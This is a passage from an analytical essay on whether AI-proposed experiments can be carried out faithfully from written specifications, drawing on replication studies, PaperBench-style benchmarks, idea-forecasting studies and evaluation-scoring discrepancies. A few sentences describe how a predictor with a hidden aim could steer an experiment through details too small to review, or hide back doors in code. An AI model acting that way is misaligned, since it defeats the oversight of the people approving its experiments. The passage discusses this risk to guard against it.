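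The team could not write a complete protocol for any of the 193 experiments from the published paper alone. They graded how much clarification each one needed from the original authors: "few" for 17 experiments, "some" for 77, "moderate" for 60, "strong" for 29 and "extreme" for 10. The description of one experiment in the easiest group left out the catalogue numbers for its materials and the density of the cells when the researchers introduced new genetic material. In one of the extreme cases, the authors did not state how many cells they injected into the mice, on which days they took measurements, or how they calculated the reported ratios.

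Some descriptions looked complete but fitted several different experiments. In a study of the protein caveolin-1, several strains of genetically altered mice matched the text, and the team used the right one only because the authors supplied the stock numbers. The authors also explained how long they had kept the mice alive, which had depended on their ethics committee's rules for euthanasia. In a study of prostate tumours, the authors had not said how they decided which areas of a stained tissue sample counted as positive, so the team had to work out a rule. The team also filled in missing steps for growing the tumours with the replicating laboratory's standard approach. In this way, an executor's usual methods can become part of an experiment, and another laboratory's methods may differ.

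The original authors were extremely or very helpful for 41 per cent of experiments. For 32 per cent they were not helpful at all or did not respond. Although the protocols had been peer-reviewed and often included the authors' comments, 67 per cent needed changes once laboratory work started, and the team could carry out only 41 per cent of those changes. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes what happened with 11 papers, out of 29 with published plans, whose replications the team did not finish. For four of them, work began but produced no experimental outcome. For the others, the causes included mundane technical problems and unexpected difficulties with the methods.

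Incomplete text was only one reason the project shrank from 193 experiments to 50. The team also struggled to get data and materials, and cells and mice vary in ways that a computer program does not. The loss limited what anyone could conclude, because *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports results for only about a quarter of the planned experiments, and those may not be typical of the rest.

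### Turning fidelity into a number

Raff judged each paper only as a success or a failure. *PaperBench*, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), measures how fully each attempt reproduces the paper. In this benchmark, developed at OpenAI, an AI agent receives a machine-learning paper and must write all the code from scratch. The evaluators then run that code on a fresh machine, so that the agent cannot pass off typed-in numbers as results. The executor here is a language model, which the Scientist AI proposal would not allow, but its performance still indicates whether a capable reader can rebuild the experiment from the text.

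The benchmark covers 20 papers. For each one, two research engineers drafted a rubric and an original author checked it. The rubric is a tree. At the top is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions, and each branch divides this into smaller requirements until an expert could check any one of them in under 15 minutes. These smallest requirements, the leaves, number 8,316 across the benchmark. Some concern whether the code is correct, others whether it ran, and others whether its output matches the paper. A language model acting as judge marks each leaf 1 or 0. The score of any higher requirement is the weighted average of the requirements directly below it,

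s = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the importance that the rubric's writers gave to requirement i.

The leaves are very specific. One, for a reinforcement learning paper, requires the program to sort rewards into 32 bins by rescaling each reward to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. Even then, the programmer has to choose how to handle the largest possible reward, which comes out as 32 and would need a 33rd bin, since the bins are numbered 0 to 31.

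A small invented rubric for the medical fine-tuning experiment shows how the scoring works when three executors make mistakes. The first trains both copies of the model on the same file. The second swaps the two files, so the copy labelled "correct" learns the wrong answers. The third uses ten warm-up steps instead of five and drops ten of the 180 answers because they are unreadable.

| Branch and weight | Leaf and weight | Same file twice | Files swapped | Minor departures |
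|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (3) | Both jobs use the stated training settings (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Each copy trains on the file meant for it (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | The scoring rule matches the definition of deception (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Execution (2) | Both training jobs finish (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | The log contains all 180 answers from each copy (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result (1) | The copy labelled "wrong" deceives clearly more often (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
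| **Score** | | **71%** | **71%** | **58%** |

For the first executor, the code branch scores 3/4, execution 1 and the result 0, so the total is (3 × 0.75 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/6 = 0.71. But the experiment is worthless because it compares a model with itself. The second executor gets the same score and would report the opposite of the truth, that correct medical training makes a model deceptive. The third executor gets the lowest score, although it is the only one to reach a sound conclusion.

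The problem is worse for a new experiment. The rubric's result branch can be scored only if somebody already knows the answer, and a team running an experiment for the first time does not. Without that branch, the first two executors score 85 per cent and the third 50 per cent. The team could require the correct files and set the whole score to zero if that requirement fails. But this works only for details that somebody has already recognised as critical, since an unrecognised one would not appear in the rubric. Starace and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their trees, which do not record exactly which requirements depend on which others.

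Real rubrics dilute a fatal mistake even further. The average PaperBench rubric has about 416 leaves, so if all had equal weight, one wrong leaf would lower the score by about a quarter of a percentage point. When Starace and colleagues compared the standard judge model with human graders, it misgraded one leaf in six. Over hundreds of leaves, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the total may still be roughly right, but that doesn't help if the judge misgrades the one leaf that overturns the result. Asking human reviewers to rate overall faithfulness would avoid diluting the mistake across hundreds of scores, but they would still have to notice the same detail.

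### How well people and models score

To find out how well people do, Starace and colleagues recruited eight participants who had a doctorate in machine learning or were working towards one. Each worked on the papers they felt most confident about replicating. On three papers, the best of three attempts scored 41.4 per cent on average after 48 hours of work. The participants had a list of clarifications from the original authors and could use AI assistants. Starace and colleagues had also excluded papers without enough detail to replicate, so the low score doesn't show that 59 per cent of the necessary information was missing. People spent their first hours reading and ran out of time, and a replication of this kind usually takes an expert at least several days.

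In 2025, the best AI agent in the main experiment scored 21.0 per cent on the full set of papers. The AI developer Qwen has since listed PaperBench scores of 93.0 for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5. These scores can be fairly compared with the human figure only if the runs used the same version of the benchmark. An easier version, PaperBench Code-Dev, checks whether the code looks correct without running it, and OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4 per cent on that version against 24.4 per cent on the full one. On either version, scores near 90 mean that the best models can now turn most of a machine-learning paper, with its authors' clarifications, into code that a judge accepts.

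Experiments in other sciences remain much harder to reproduce. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) set 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. They write that papers in these fields "are not executable specifications", so each task comes with a further description of what to reproduce and what evidence to provide. A full reproduction required a score above 90 per cent. The best of the ten systems, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59 per cent and fully reproduced only 13 tasks. For 71 of the 93 tasks, no system achieved a full reproduction.

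The systems usually built and ran something plausible, but had more trouble getting evidence that supported the paper's claim. When GPT-6 Astra simulated a component that guides light into an optical chip, it received full marks for running the simulation but 41.9 per cent for validating the result. Across all systems, 304 attempts scored at least 80 per cent on both building the model and running it, but only 53 counted as full reproductions. A pass doesn't guarantee that every detail is right. The median task has 38 criteria, so with equal weights an attempt could fail three of them and still score 92 per cent.

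Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-Bench*, use the term "semantic drift" for generated code that runs but silently departs from the paper. They broke 30 machine-learning papers into 1,491 implementation claims, and a language model scored how well the code matched each claim on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. The best of 12 combinations of model and scaffold averaged 0.301, but none of the four models was at the frontier, so the figure is a poor guide to what the best systems can do. Single numbers, such as a learning rate, were the easiest to get right, and experimental protocols were the hardest, because choosing a dataset, a baseline and a way of measuring success involves many smaller decisions that all have to be correct. Most of the claims that scored zero had been implemented wrongly or filled with a placeholder, rather than overlooked.

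Agents do far better when they start from the original code than from a written description. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun released code, and finds that agents are now so accurate that the remaining problems include shortcuts and correct answers marked as wrong. So much of the difficulty must lie in turning the text into code, and a predictor could avoid that step by supplying the code. But the approver would then have to understand a program instead of a description, and Bengio and colleagues' warning about back doors that people cannot detect would apply.

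A detailed structured record is a possible compromise. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes such records for AI agents. Software can check a record for empty fields, but it can't detect a field that nobody thought to include.

### Asking the predictor

Raff's correspondence suggests that being able to question a specification's author helps a great deal, and a predictor would be easier to reach than most authors. An executor could ask it hundreds of questions at any hour. But if an engineer asked how many warm-up steps to use in a new experiment, the predictor would have to make a design decision, whereas the cancer researchers who asked which mice to use needed a fact about what the original laboratory had done. Nobody has yet shown that a predictor would make such decisions well.

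The executor must also notice a gap in the description before they can ask about it. Some gaps are obvious, such as a missing dataset, because the training script will not start without one. Others are easy to miss because the software has a default value or the executor follows a habit. For example, an engineer whose usual script cuts off long answers at 512 tokens (word fragments) may never think of this as a choice, although it could remove the part of an answer where the deception occurs.

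A simple calculation shows how much depends on noticing. Suppose a specification leaves ten gaps that could each change the result. The executor notices any given gap with probability d and then gets the right answer from the predictor. An unnoticed gap still turns out right with probability g, because the default happens to be suitable. If the gaps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

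[d + (1 − d)g]¹⁰.

Suppose g is one half. An executor who never asks questions has about one chance in a thousand of running the intended experiment. Noticing and asking about 80 per cent of the gaps raises this to 35 per cent, and 95 per cent raises it to 78 per cent. Even if the predictor never makes a mistake, an executor who misses one gap in twenty would therefore still run the wrong experiment about a fifth of the time.

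To help find gaps in the specification, the team could ask the predictor to list every choice left open and forecast the outcome under each option. If the probability of a rise in deception is 0.9 with one learning rate and 0.4 with another, the specification must state the learning rate, but if the forecasts are 0.90 and 0.89, the engineer can choose. Human authors rarely provide such a list. The forecasts are only as good as the predictor, however, and the list cannot include mistakes that the executor has yet to make, such as loading the wrong file.

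To catch those mistakes, the executor could return the finished script and settings before the run and ask whether they match the specification. This check would not depend on the executor noticing anything. Language models already do similar work as judges, with moderate success. In a sample of 200 claims, Hu, Pan and colleagues agreed with their judge's score about 87 per cent of the time. A better model would presumably catch more mistakes, but comparing texts cannot reveal that a correctly named file has the wrong contents.

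Every answer also changes the specification, so an approval given before the questions no longer covers the whole experiment. A predictor with a hidden aim could use a long exchange to steer the run through details that seem too small to review. The team can reduce both risks by adding each question and answer to the specification and sending it back for approval before the run. This would also leave the next executor with fewer gaps to fill.

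## Forty-three researchers carry out ideas assigned to them

A predictive AI that recommended an untried experiment could make mistakes that showed only when somebody carried it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, come close to testing this. They assigned 43 researchers plans to carry out for new projects in natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language). A language model had written 24 of the plans, and human experts had written the other 19.

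An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI plans. This agent differs greatly from the predictor in the Scientist AI proposal. Nobody had trained it to give consistent probabilities or to seek information gain, and its plans proposed ways to improve a model's performance rather than tests to decide between theories. The study is therefore better evidence about how people treat a plan they receive than about how good a predictor's plans would be.

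### Assignment, rules and dropouts

The plans came from an earlier study by the same group, in which reviewers had judged the AI's ideas more novel than the experts'. Every plan was meant to be feasible within three months and dealt with one of seven topics, such as safety, factual accuracy or coding. Participants named their preferred topics, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a plan from those topics. People therefore worked in areas they knew but could not pick the plans that looked most promising. Neither the participants nor the later reviewers knew whether a person or a model had written a plan.

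Each participant had three months to run the proposed experiments and submit the code and a short paper. Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing, and covered all computing costs. The average project took 103 hours. Afterwards, 58 expert reviewers wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project, based on both the paper and the code.

Participants could change the details of an experiment but could not substantially change the proposed method. They had to list every change they wanted. Si and colleagues checked these lists by hand and could refuse an amended plan.

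Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished. One project ended because the plan was so vague that the participant would have had to invent details of the method. The other 22 people left for personal reasons, though these could include losing patience with a project that was going badly. If people abandoned weak plans more often than strong ones, the finished projects make the plans as a whole look better than they were.

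Only one plan in 66 was too vague to follow, a far better record than that of the papers in the cancer replication project. But the NLP researchers had an easier task, because they had no earlier run to match and could fill a gap with any sensible choice of their own.

### What the executors changed

After scoring each project, the reviewers saw an outline of the original plan and rated how faithfully the paper had followed it. Papers based on the AI's plans averaged 6.42 out of 10, and those based on human plans averaged 6.48. A 6 means the core idea is intact but the implementation and set-up have some notable changes, and an 8 means only minor modifications. So the experiments differed noticeably from the plans, even though the researchers were well qualified, paid, and not allowed to change the method.

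Si and colleagues sorted all the changes by type. The examples come from individual projects.

| What changed | 19 human plans | 24 AI plans | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 11 | 18 | Removed a dataset that does not exist |
| Evaluation metric | 5 | 13 | Measured the rate of bias instead of factual accuracy |
| Human evaluation made automatic | 0 | 6 | Used a language model as judge instead of native speakers |
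| Model | 10 | 12 | Replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with newer models |
| Hyperparameters | 7 | 7 | Chose how much randomness to allow in the model's answers |
| Baseline | 6 | 4 | Dropped a comparison method that cannot run on a closed commercial model |
| Analysis | 4 | 7 | Added a test of how much each part of the method contributes |
| Prompt wording | 13 | 7 | Wrote the missing prompt for scoring the relevance of a passage |
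| **Total** | **56** | **74** | |
| **Average per plan** | **2.9** | **3.1** | |

Executors made almost the same average number of changes to AI and human plans, but the types of change differed. They altered how success was measured (the metric, or the switch away from human evaluation) 19 times in 24 AI plans and 5 times in 19 human plans, about three times as often per AI plan. They supplied or altered prompt wording more than twice as often in the human plans. The numbers are small, but it seems that the human authors tended to leave things out, while the model tended to name data and measures that the executor then replaced or added to.

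A wrong detail can be harder to spot than a missing one. The AI-written plan "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting" called for ethical dilemmas from a "Moral Scenarios dataset", an instruction that looks complete. The executor discovered that no such dataset existed and removed it from the plan. A scripted pipeline would have stopped with an error or, worse, loaded another file with a similar name.

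### From native speakers to an automatic judge

Another AI-written plan, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", aimed to make a model's output better suited to different cultures. It proposed experiments on two existing datasets, OpenSubtitles and XNLI, followed by a study in which cultural experts and native speakers of several languages would rate the results. One reviewer who read only the plan wrote that the analysis with native speakers "could be a major contribution of this work".

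The executor then found that neither dataset contained the sociolinguistic information the experiments needed, and removed both. Recruiting native speakers and experts would have taken too much time and money, so the executor had a language model rate the outputs instead. A reviewer of the finished paper objected that without human ratings it was hard to know whether the outputs had become more culturally suitable or the model's ratings reflected something else in the data.

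Both changes were sensible and within the rules, since the prompting method stayed the same. But the plan was to test whether people from a culture would find the output better, and the experiment measured only a language model's preference. If somebody recorded this result as the outcome of the original specification, a predictor trained on the record would learn a claim about native speakers that nobody had tested.

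The executors dropped human evaluation from six plans, all of them written by the AI. Si and colleagues conclude that people are better at designing experiments that fit the available time. A language model can propose a panel of experts without having to recruit them. A predictor could make the same mistake unless it was told the executor's budget. Its specification could also mark the measurements that an executor must not replace.

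In one project based on a human plan, it is hard to separate the method from its details. The plan was to make a language model behave as though it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One copy of the model would sort incoming questions, while others would answer the harmless ones, deflect the dangerous ones and check the replies. The plan allowed the prompts to be rewritten if the first results were disappointing. The executor added DSPy, a software tool that automatically tries many wordings and keeps the best. With a small Llama model, this reduced accuracy on dangerous cybersecurity questions from 31.7 to 24.6 per cent. The goal was a low score, and guessing among four choices gives 25 per cent. A baseline that only added an instruction to the prompt scored 26.7 per cent, so adding DSPy probably determined which method did better. It is debatable whether DSPy refined the prompts or changed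 the method, and therefore whether the rule on changes permitted it.

### How the scores fell

Reviewers in the earlier study had scored each plan before anyone carried it out. The table compares their average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, with those the second group of reviewers gave the finished projects.

| | Human plans, before | Human plans, after | AI plans, before | AI plans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
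| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's plans fell significantly more than scores for the human plans on all four measures. The AI's plans started ahead and finished behind, but Si and colleagues found no significant difference in the final scores when they counted each project once. When they counted all 181 reviews separately, the human plans scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. That method overstates the evidence, because reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI's plans, but not that those plans were worse than the human ones.

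Scores given before execution were also poor predictors of which projects would do well. The correlation between a plan's overall score and the finished project's overall score was −0.09 for AI plans and 0.16 for human plans, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation for excitement about the AI plans was −0.32, but with only 24 plans this could be chance. The reviewers were experts in the field, so a research lead who reads a predictor's recommendation before approving it may judge its scientific value just as poorly. The study did not test whether readers can recognise a dangerous plan, which the research lead would also have to do.

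A low effectiveness score means that the proposed method failed to beat established ones, which may still be informative if people had expected it to succeed. Si and colleagues measured whether the ideas worked, while the Scientist AI would choose experiments by how much people would learn from the results.

### Did the executors cause the drop?

If the executors had made the AI's plans worse, the lower scores would reflect poor execution instead of poor ideas. Si and colleagues think the changes explain only a small part of the gap, because both groups of plans went through a similar number of changes, all to experimental details, and received nearly the same faithfulness scores. When they repeated the analysis without the six plans that had lost their human evaluation, the AI plans' overall score fell by an average of 2.01 points instead of 1.98. These figures imply that the six plans'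 scores fell by about 1.88 points, slightly less than the others, so the loss of human evaluation does not seem to explain the average fall.

This check covers only 6 of the 74 changes to AI plans. It leaves out the 13 changes of metric and 18 changes of dataset, both of which were more common per plan than in the human group. Changes can also do more damage in one group than in the other even when faithfulness scores are equal, as the rubric example with swapped training files showed.

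Other changes are less likely to be the cause. Executors changed models at about the same rate in both groups, which matters because clever prompts may help newer models less. They changed baselines less often in the AI plans. People with AI plans worked fewer hours, 94 on average against 113, which might have made their experiments less thorough and lowered their scores. But they reported knowing their topics slightly better, and reviewers rated code quality at 3.58 out of 5 in both groups. The AI's plans may simply have been quicker to carry out.

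Si and colleagues put more weight on what the reviewers could see. Before execution, many reviewers assumed that the plan they were judging would work. One wrote that an AI-written plan would be worthy of any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that it was entirely possible the method would not work. After execution, reviewers could see the results, and also whether comparisons were missing or the method needed a lot of computation. One complained that the AI-written "Empathetic Cascading Networks" barely improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy.

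This explains why scores might fall, but not why they fell further for the AI's plans, because reviewers of the human plans gained the same information. The AI's plans must also have seemed more promising than they were, or been described more persuasively. The evidence favours this explanation over the possibility that the executors spoiled the plans, but it isn't conclusive because only one person carried out each plan. If two people had independently carried out each plan, the difference between their scores would have shown how much depends on the executor.

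The findings also come from a narrow kind of research. Si and colleagues chose prompting methods because they are cheap and quick to try. An executor has more chances to make mistakes when a plan involves large training jobs or new data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model now.

### When the executor is a novice

All 43 participants had research experience, with an average of about 15 papers each. They needed that experience to notice that a dataset lacked the required information, or that a baseline could not run on a closed model. An inexperienced person might have missed these problems or not known what to do instead.

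*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial differs from the NLP study in its field, its tasks and the help the AI gave, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of skill. The result is still evidence against assuming that a capable AI's advice will make up for the inexperience of the person following it, at least for manual work and for models of that generation.

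### Forecasting which idea will win

The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of skilled work. A laboratory could save much of that time if a model could predict which ideas would succeed. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this by giving a model two ideas and a set of benchmarks and asking which idea would win on more of them. They took the ideas and results from conference papers and used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair contained at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff, to prevent the model from recalling the answer.

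Wen and colleagues' system combined a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a program that searched for and summarised earlier papers. It chose correctly in 77 per cent of test pairs. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 51 per cent. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, but the figure is hard to interpret because of their scoring rule. They showed the model every pair in both orders and counted its answer as wrong if its choice differed between them. A model that chose at random each time would score 25 per cent, and one that chose at random but kept the same choice in both orders would score 50.

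The comparison with human experts comes from a much smaller test. Twenty-five NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs. The majority vote of each group of five was right on 22 pairs in total, the best researcher in each topic was right on a combined 27, and the system was right on 29. The system's lead over the majority vote is only about one and a half standard errors. The experts did no better than chance, even though they spent about nine minutes on each pair. This agrees with the weak correlations in the study by Si and colleagues, where experts also had trouble telling from a description what would work.

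Published papers are an unrepresentative sample, because authors seldom publish methods that fail. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested their system on 35 ideas from the study by Si and colleagues, including AI-written ones, whose results had never appeared online. Accuracy fell to 63.6 per cent. The set is small, but it resembles a laboratory's list of untested proposals more closely than the conference papers do.

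A forecast with that accuracy can't replace an experiment. Suppose two ideas are equally likely to win and a forecast is right with probability a, whichever idea is better. The forecast then provides 1 − H(a) bits, where H(a) is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability a. This is about 0.05 bits at 63.6 per cent accuracy and 0.22 bits at 77 per cent, compared with 1 bit from an experiment that settled the question. But a forecast takes almost no effort, so it can still help decide what to run. A laboratory that sorted 20 ideas into ten pairs and ran only the forecast winner of each pair would save about 1,000 hours, at the study's average time per idea. At the lower accuracy, it would keep the better idea in six or seven pairs, compared with five if it tossed a coin.

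The laboratory would never learn that some of the ideas it had discarded were better, and the forecaster's mistakes about them would go uncorrected, because nobody would test those ideas. To prevent this, the laboratory could test a few of the rejected ideas, chosen at random.

Later work suggests that forecasting does not need a large model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for NLP benchmarks. After fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly in 77.1 per cent of test pairs, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Like Wen and colleagues, they counted a choice as correct only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two ideas.

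Results were weaker in other fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, their best model scored 49.1 per cent and GPT-5 scored 46.0. Both scores are well above the 25 per cent expected from flipping a coin each time, but a model that guessed at random and stuck to each guess would do about as well, so they do not show that either model could identify the better idea.

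Mule and colleagues also trained versions that explain their choice before giving it, which might help a person who has to approve an experiment. The version that scored 49.1 per cent also had the highest score of their models on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, at 67.5 per cent. During training, however, its explanations became shorter, and some favoured an idea for being "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. A person who relied on such an explanation would be checking a reason that had little to do with the forecast.

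A Scientist AI would need to give reliable probabilities as well as choose between two ideas. Running an experiment teaches little if its outcome is nearly certain, so reliable probabilities would show which runs to skip. Both studies score only the final choice. A model that was right 77 per cent of the time might give high confidence in easy cases and low confidence in hard ones, or it might give the same confidence in all of them. A laboratory could safely skip runs to save computing time only if the model's confidence varied in the first way.

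### Choosing between safety proposals

Safety research often lacks a benchmark for deciding which idea is best. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) therefore tested whether models' judgements match those of experienced safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

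The researchers' first judgements agreed with those of colleagues outside their discussion pair only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, again after discussion and with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

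Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of pairs. The others, including the later releases Kimi K3 and Opus 5, were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Fable 5's lead over chance is narrow, since the standard error with 92 pairs is about five points. Many models were sensitive to the order of the proposals and, despite instructions not to, put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question.

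That second habit matters for a predictor because a laboratory would often use it to choose between several experiments on the same question. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that its choices matched the researchers' on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Across models, hiding the question raised agreement on those pairs by 17 percentage points.

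A low score is harder to interpret. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so TASTE measures agreement with people's opinions of plans. Si and colleagues found that such opinions barely correlated with how the finished projects turned out, and the experts in the study by Wen and colleagues could not predict which ideas would do better. A model could therefore disagree with the researchers and still choose the more useful experiment. The researchers may be better at judging whether a safety question matters than whether a method will work, but TASTE does not measure the two judgments separately.

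In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model used few tokens and could not search the web. The reader argued that neither had much chance to form a considered view. Another pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not. One of the people behind the benchmark accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

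Models do much better when the test depends on results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, while a fixed coding agent carried them out and reported back. The score depends on how much computing time a model needs to match the best attempt by a human expert. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half the expert's computing time (a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record is therefore a poor guide to what current models can propose.

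Opus 5.5 saw the result of each experiment before designing the next, so it could recover from a bad first choice. *TasteVal* measures that ability together with the quality of the initial design. The Scientist AI would lack this advantage, because under Bengio and colleagues' proposal new results would normally reach the predictor only when it was retrained. The models judging the TASTE proposals had to decide before seeing any results, as did the reviewers who read the plans in the study by Si and colleagues.

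## Evaluation and training scripts that did not run what was specified

The researchers in the study by Si and colleagues replaced datasets, changed metrics and wrote missing prompts, each in their own way. A fixed script makes no such changes and treats the hundredth model the same way as the first, so laboratories rely on scripts for large evaluations and training jobs. But a script that departs from the specification does so in the same way on every run, and people can mistake the agreement between runs for confirmation. The best-documented examples come from evaluations and training runs that people designed without a predictor, so they are evidence only about execution.

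### One test, three scoring rules

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran the leaderboard as a public ranking of language models. The disputed scores were for MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of four-choice questions in 57 subjects. The largest model, LLaMA-65B, scored 0.637 in the paper but 0.488 with the leaderboard's software.

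Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the code that turns a model's output into marks. Three widely used programs all produced an "MMLU score", each by its own rule:

- The original code, by the Berkeley team that created the test, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. The model gets the mark if the right letter has the highest of the four. Meta had adapted this code.
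- HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, uses the token that the model would actually produce next. Anything except the right letter is wrong.
- The Evaluation Harness, by the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and text together. It could also divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, so that long answers were not at a disadvantage. The leaderboard used this program.

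One of the test's questions is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the right answer is A. The probabilities and token counts below are invented. The model also has a 0.35 chance of starting its reply with the word "The".

| Answer | Letter | Text, given the letter | Whole answer | Tokens | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 10 | −0.19 |
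| B. only in the presence of insulin | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 9 | −0.31 |
| C. via hexokinase | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 5 | −0.34 |
| D. via monocarboxylic acid transporters | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 9 | −0.41 |

The original code marks the model right, because A is the most probable of the four letters. HELM marks it wrong, because the most probable token is "The". The Harness picks C and marks the model wrong if it compares whole answers, but picks A and marks it right if it divides by length. In practice the probabilities would also differ, because the programs worded the prompt differently. For example, the Harness left out the opening line that names the subject and added the word "Choices".

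Over the whole test, the effect depended on the model:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower with the Harness than under the original rule. Falcon-7B, which did no better than guessing under the original rule, scored almost 10 points higher. The Harness also ranked Falcon-40B above both LLaMA models. Using the same script for every model therefore did not make the comparison fair. Repeating the evaluation would not have helped, since the same version of the Harness would have ranked Falcon-40B first again.

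Keeping the software at a fixed version can even preserve a mistake. In a forum thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user blamed part of the gap on a fault in how the leaderboard's version of the Harness split text into tokens, and reported that a later version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average. The Harness's volunteers eventually changed its MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. Even then, the test's name did not reliably show what had been run. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still criticized developers for reporting scores from non-standard prompts.

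### Seeds and settings

Even after a team agrees on the scoring rule, the instruction "report accuracy on AIME'24" leaves it many settings to choose. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared how developers had tested their models on AIME'24, a set of 30 questions from a 2024 mathematics competition. Temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, ranged from 0 to 0.7, and the limit on an answer's length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Some developers averaged 64 attempts and others made one.

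Hochlehnert and colleagues varied one factor at a time, using models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. One more correct answer on AIME'24 raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

| What they varied | Largest difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points |
| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p (how many of the less likely tokens the model may choose from) | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 8 points |
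| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

Chance probably accounts for a good deal of the last two figures. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five clusters of machines, with ten seeds on each. If individual runs have a standard deviation of six points, chance alone would put about four points between the best and worst of five ten-seed averages. The software comparison used only three seeds for each of two models. The first model scored 26.6 per cent with both programs. The second scored 22.2 per cent with one program and 17.7 per cent with the other, a gap of about one standard error.

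The seed matters so much because the test, AIME'24, is short. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point for several other models, averaged 28.7 per cent over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The developers of Open-RS, a set of three models, had reported that further training produced gains of 10 to 15 per cent over it on several benchmarks. Over ten seeds, the three models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 per cent on AIME'24, and even the largest of these gains is less than one standard error. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0 per cent, more than three standard errors above the starting point, so its improvement held up.

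Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. Ten seeds are enough to confirm a gain of eight points but not a gain of two. If the standard deviation is five points, the difference between two models run on K seeds each has a standard error of 5 × √(2/K), which is 2.2 points for ten seeds and one point for 50. More seeds also cannot make up for having only 30 questions, because every run uses the same 30.

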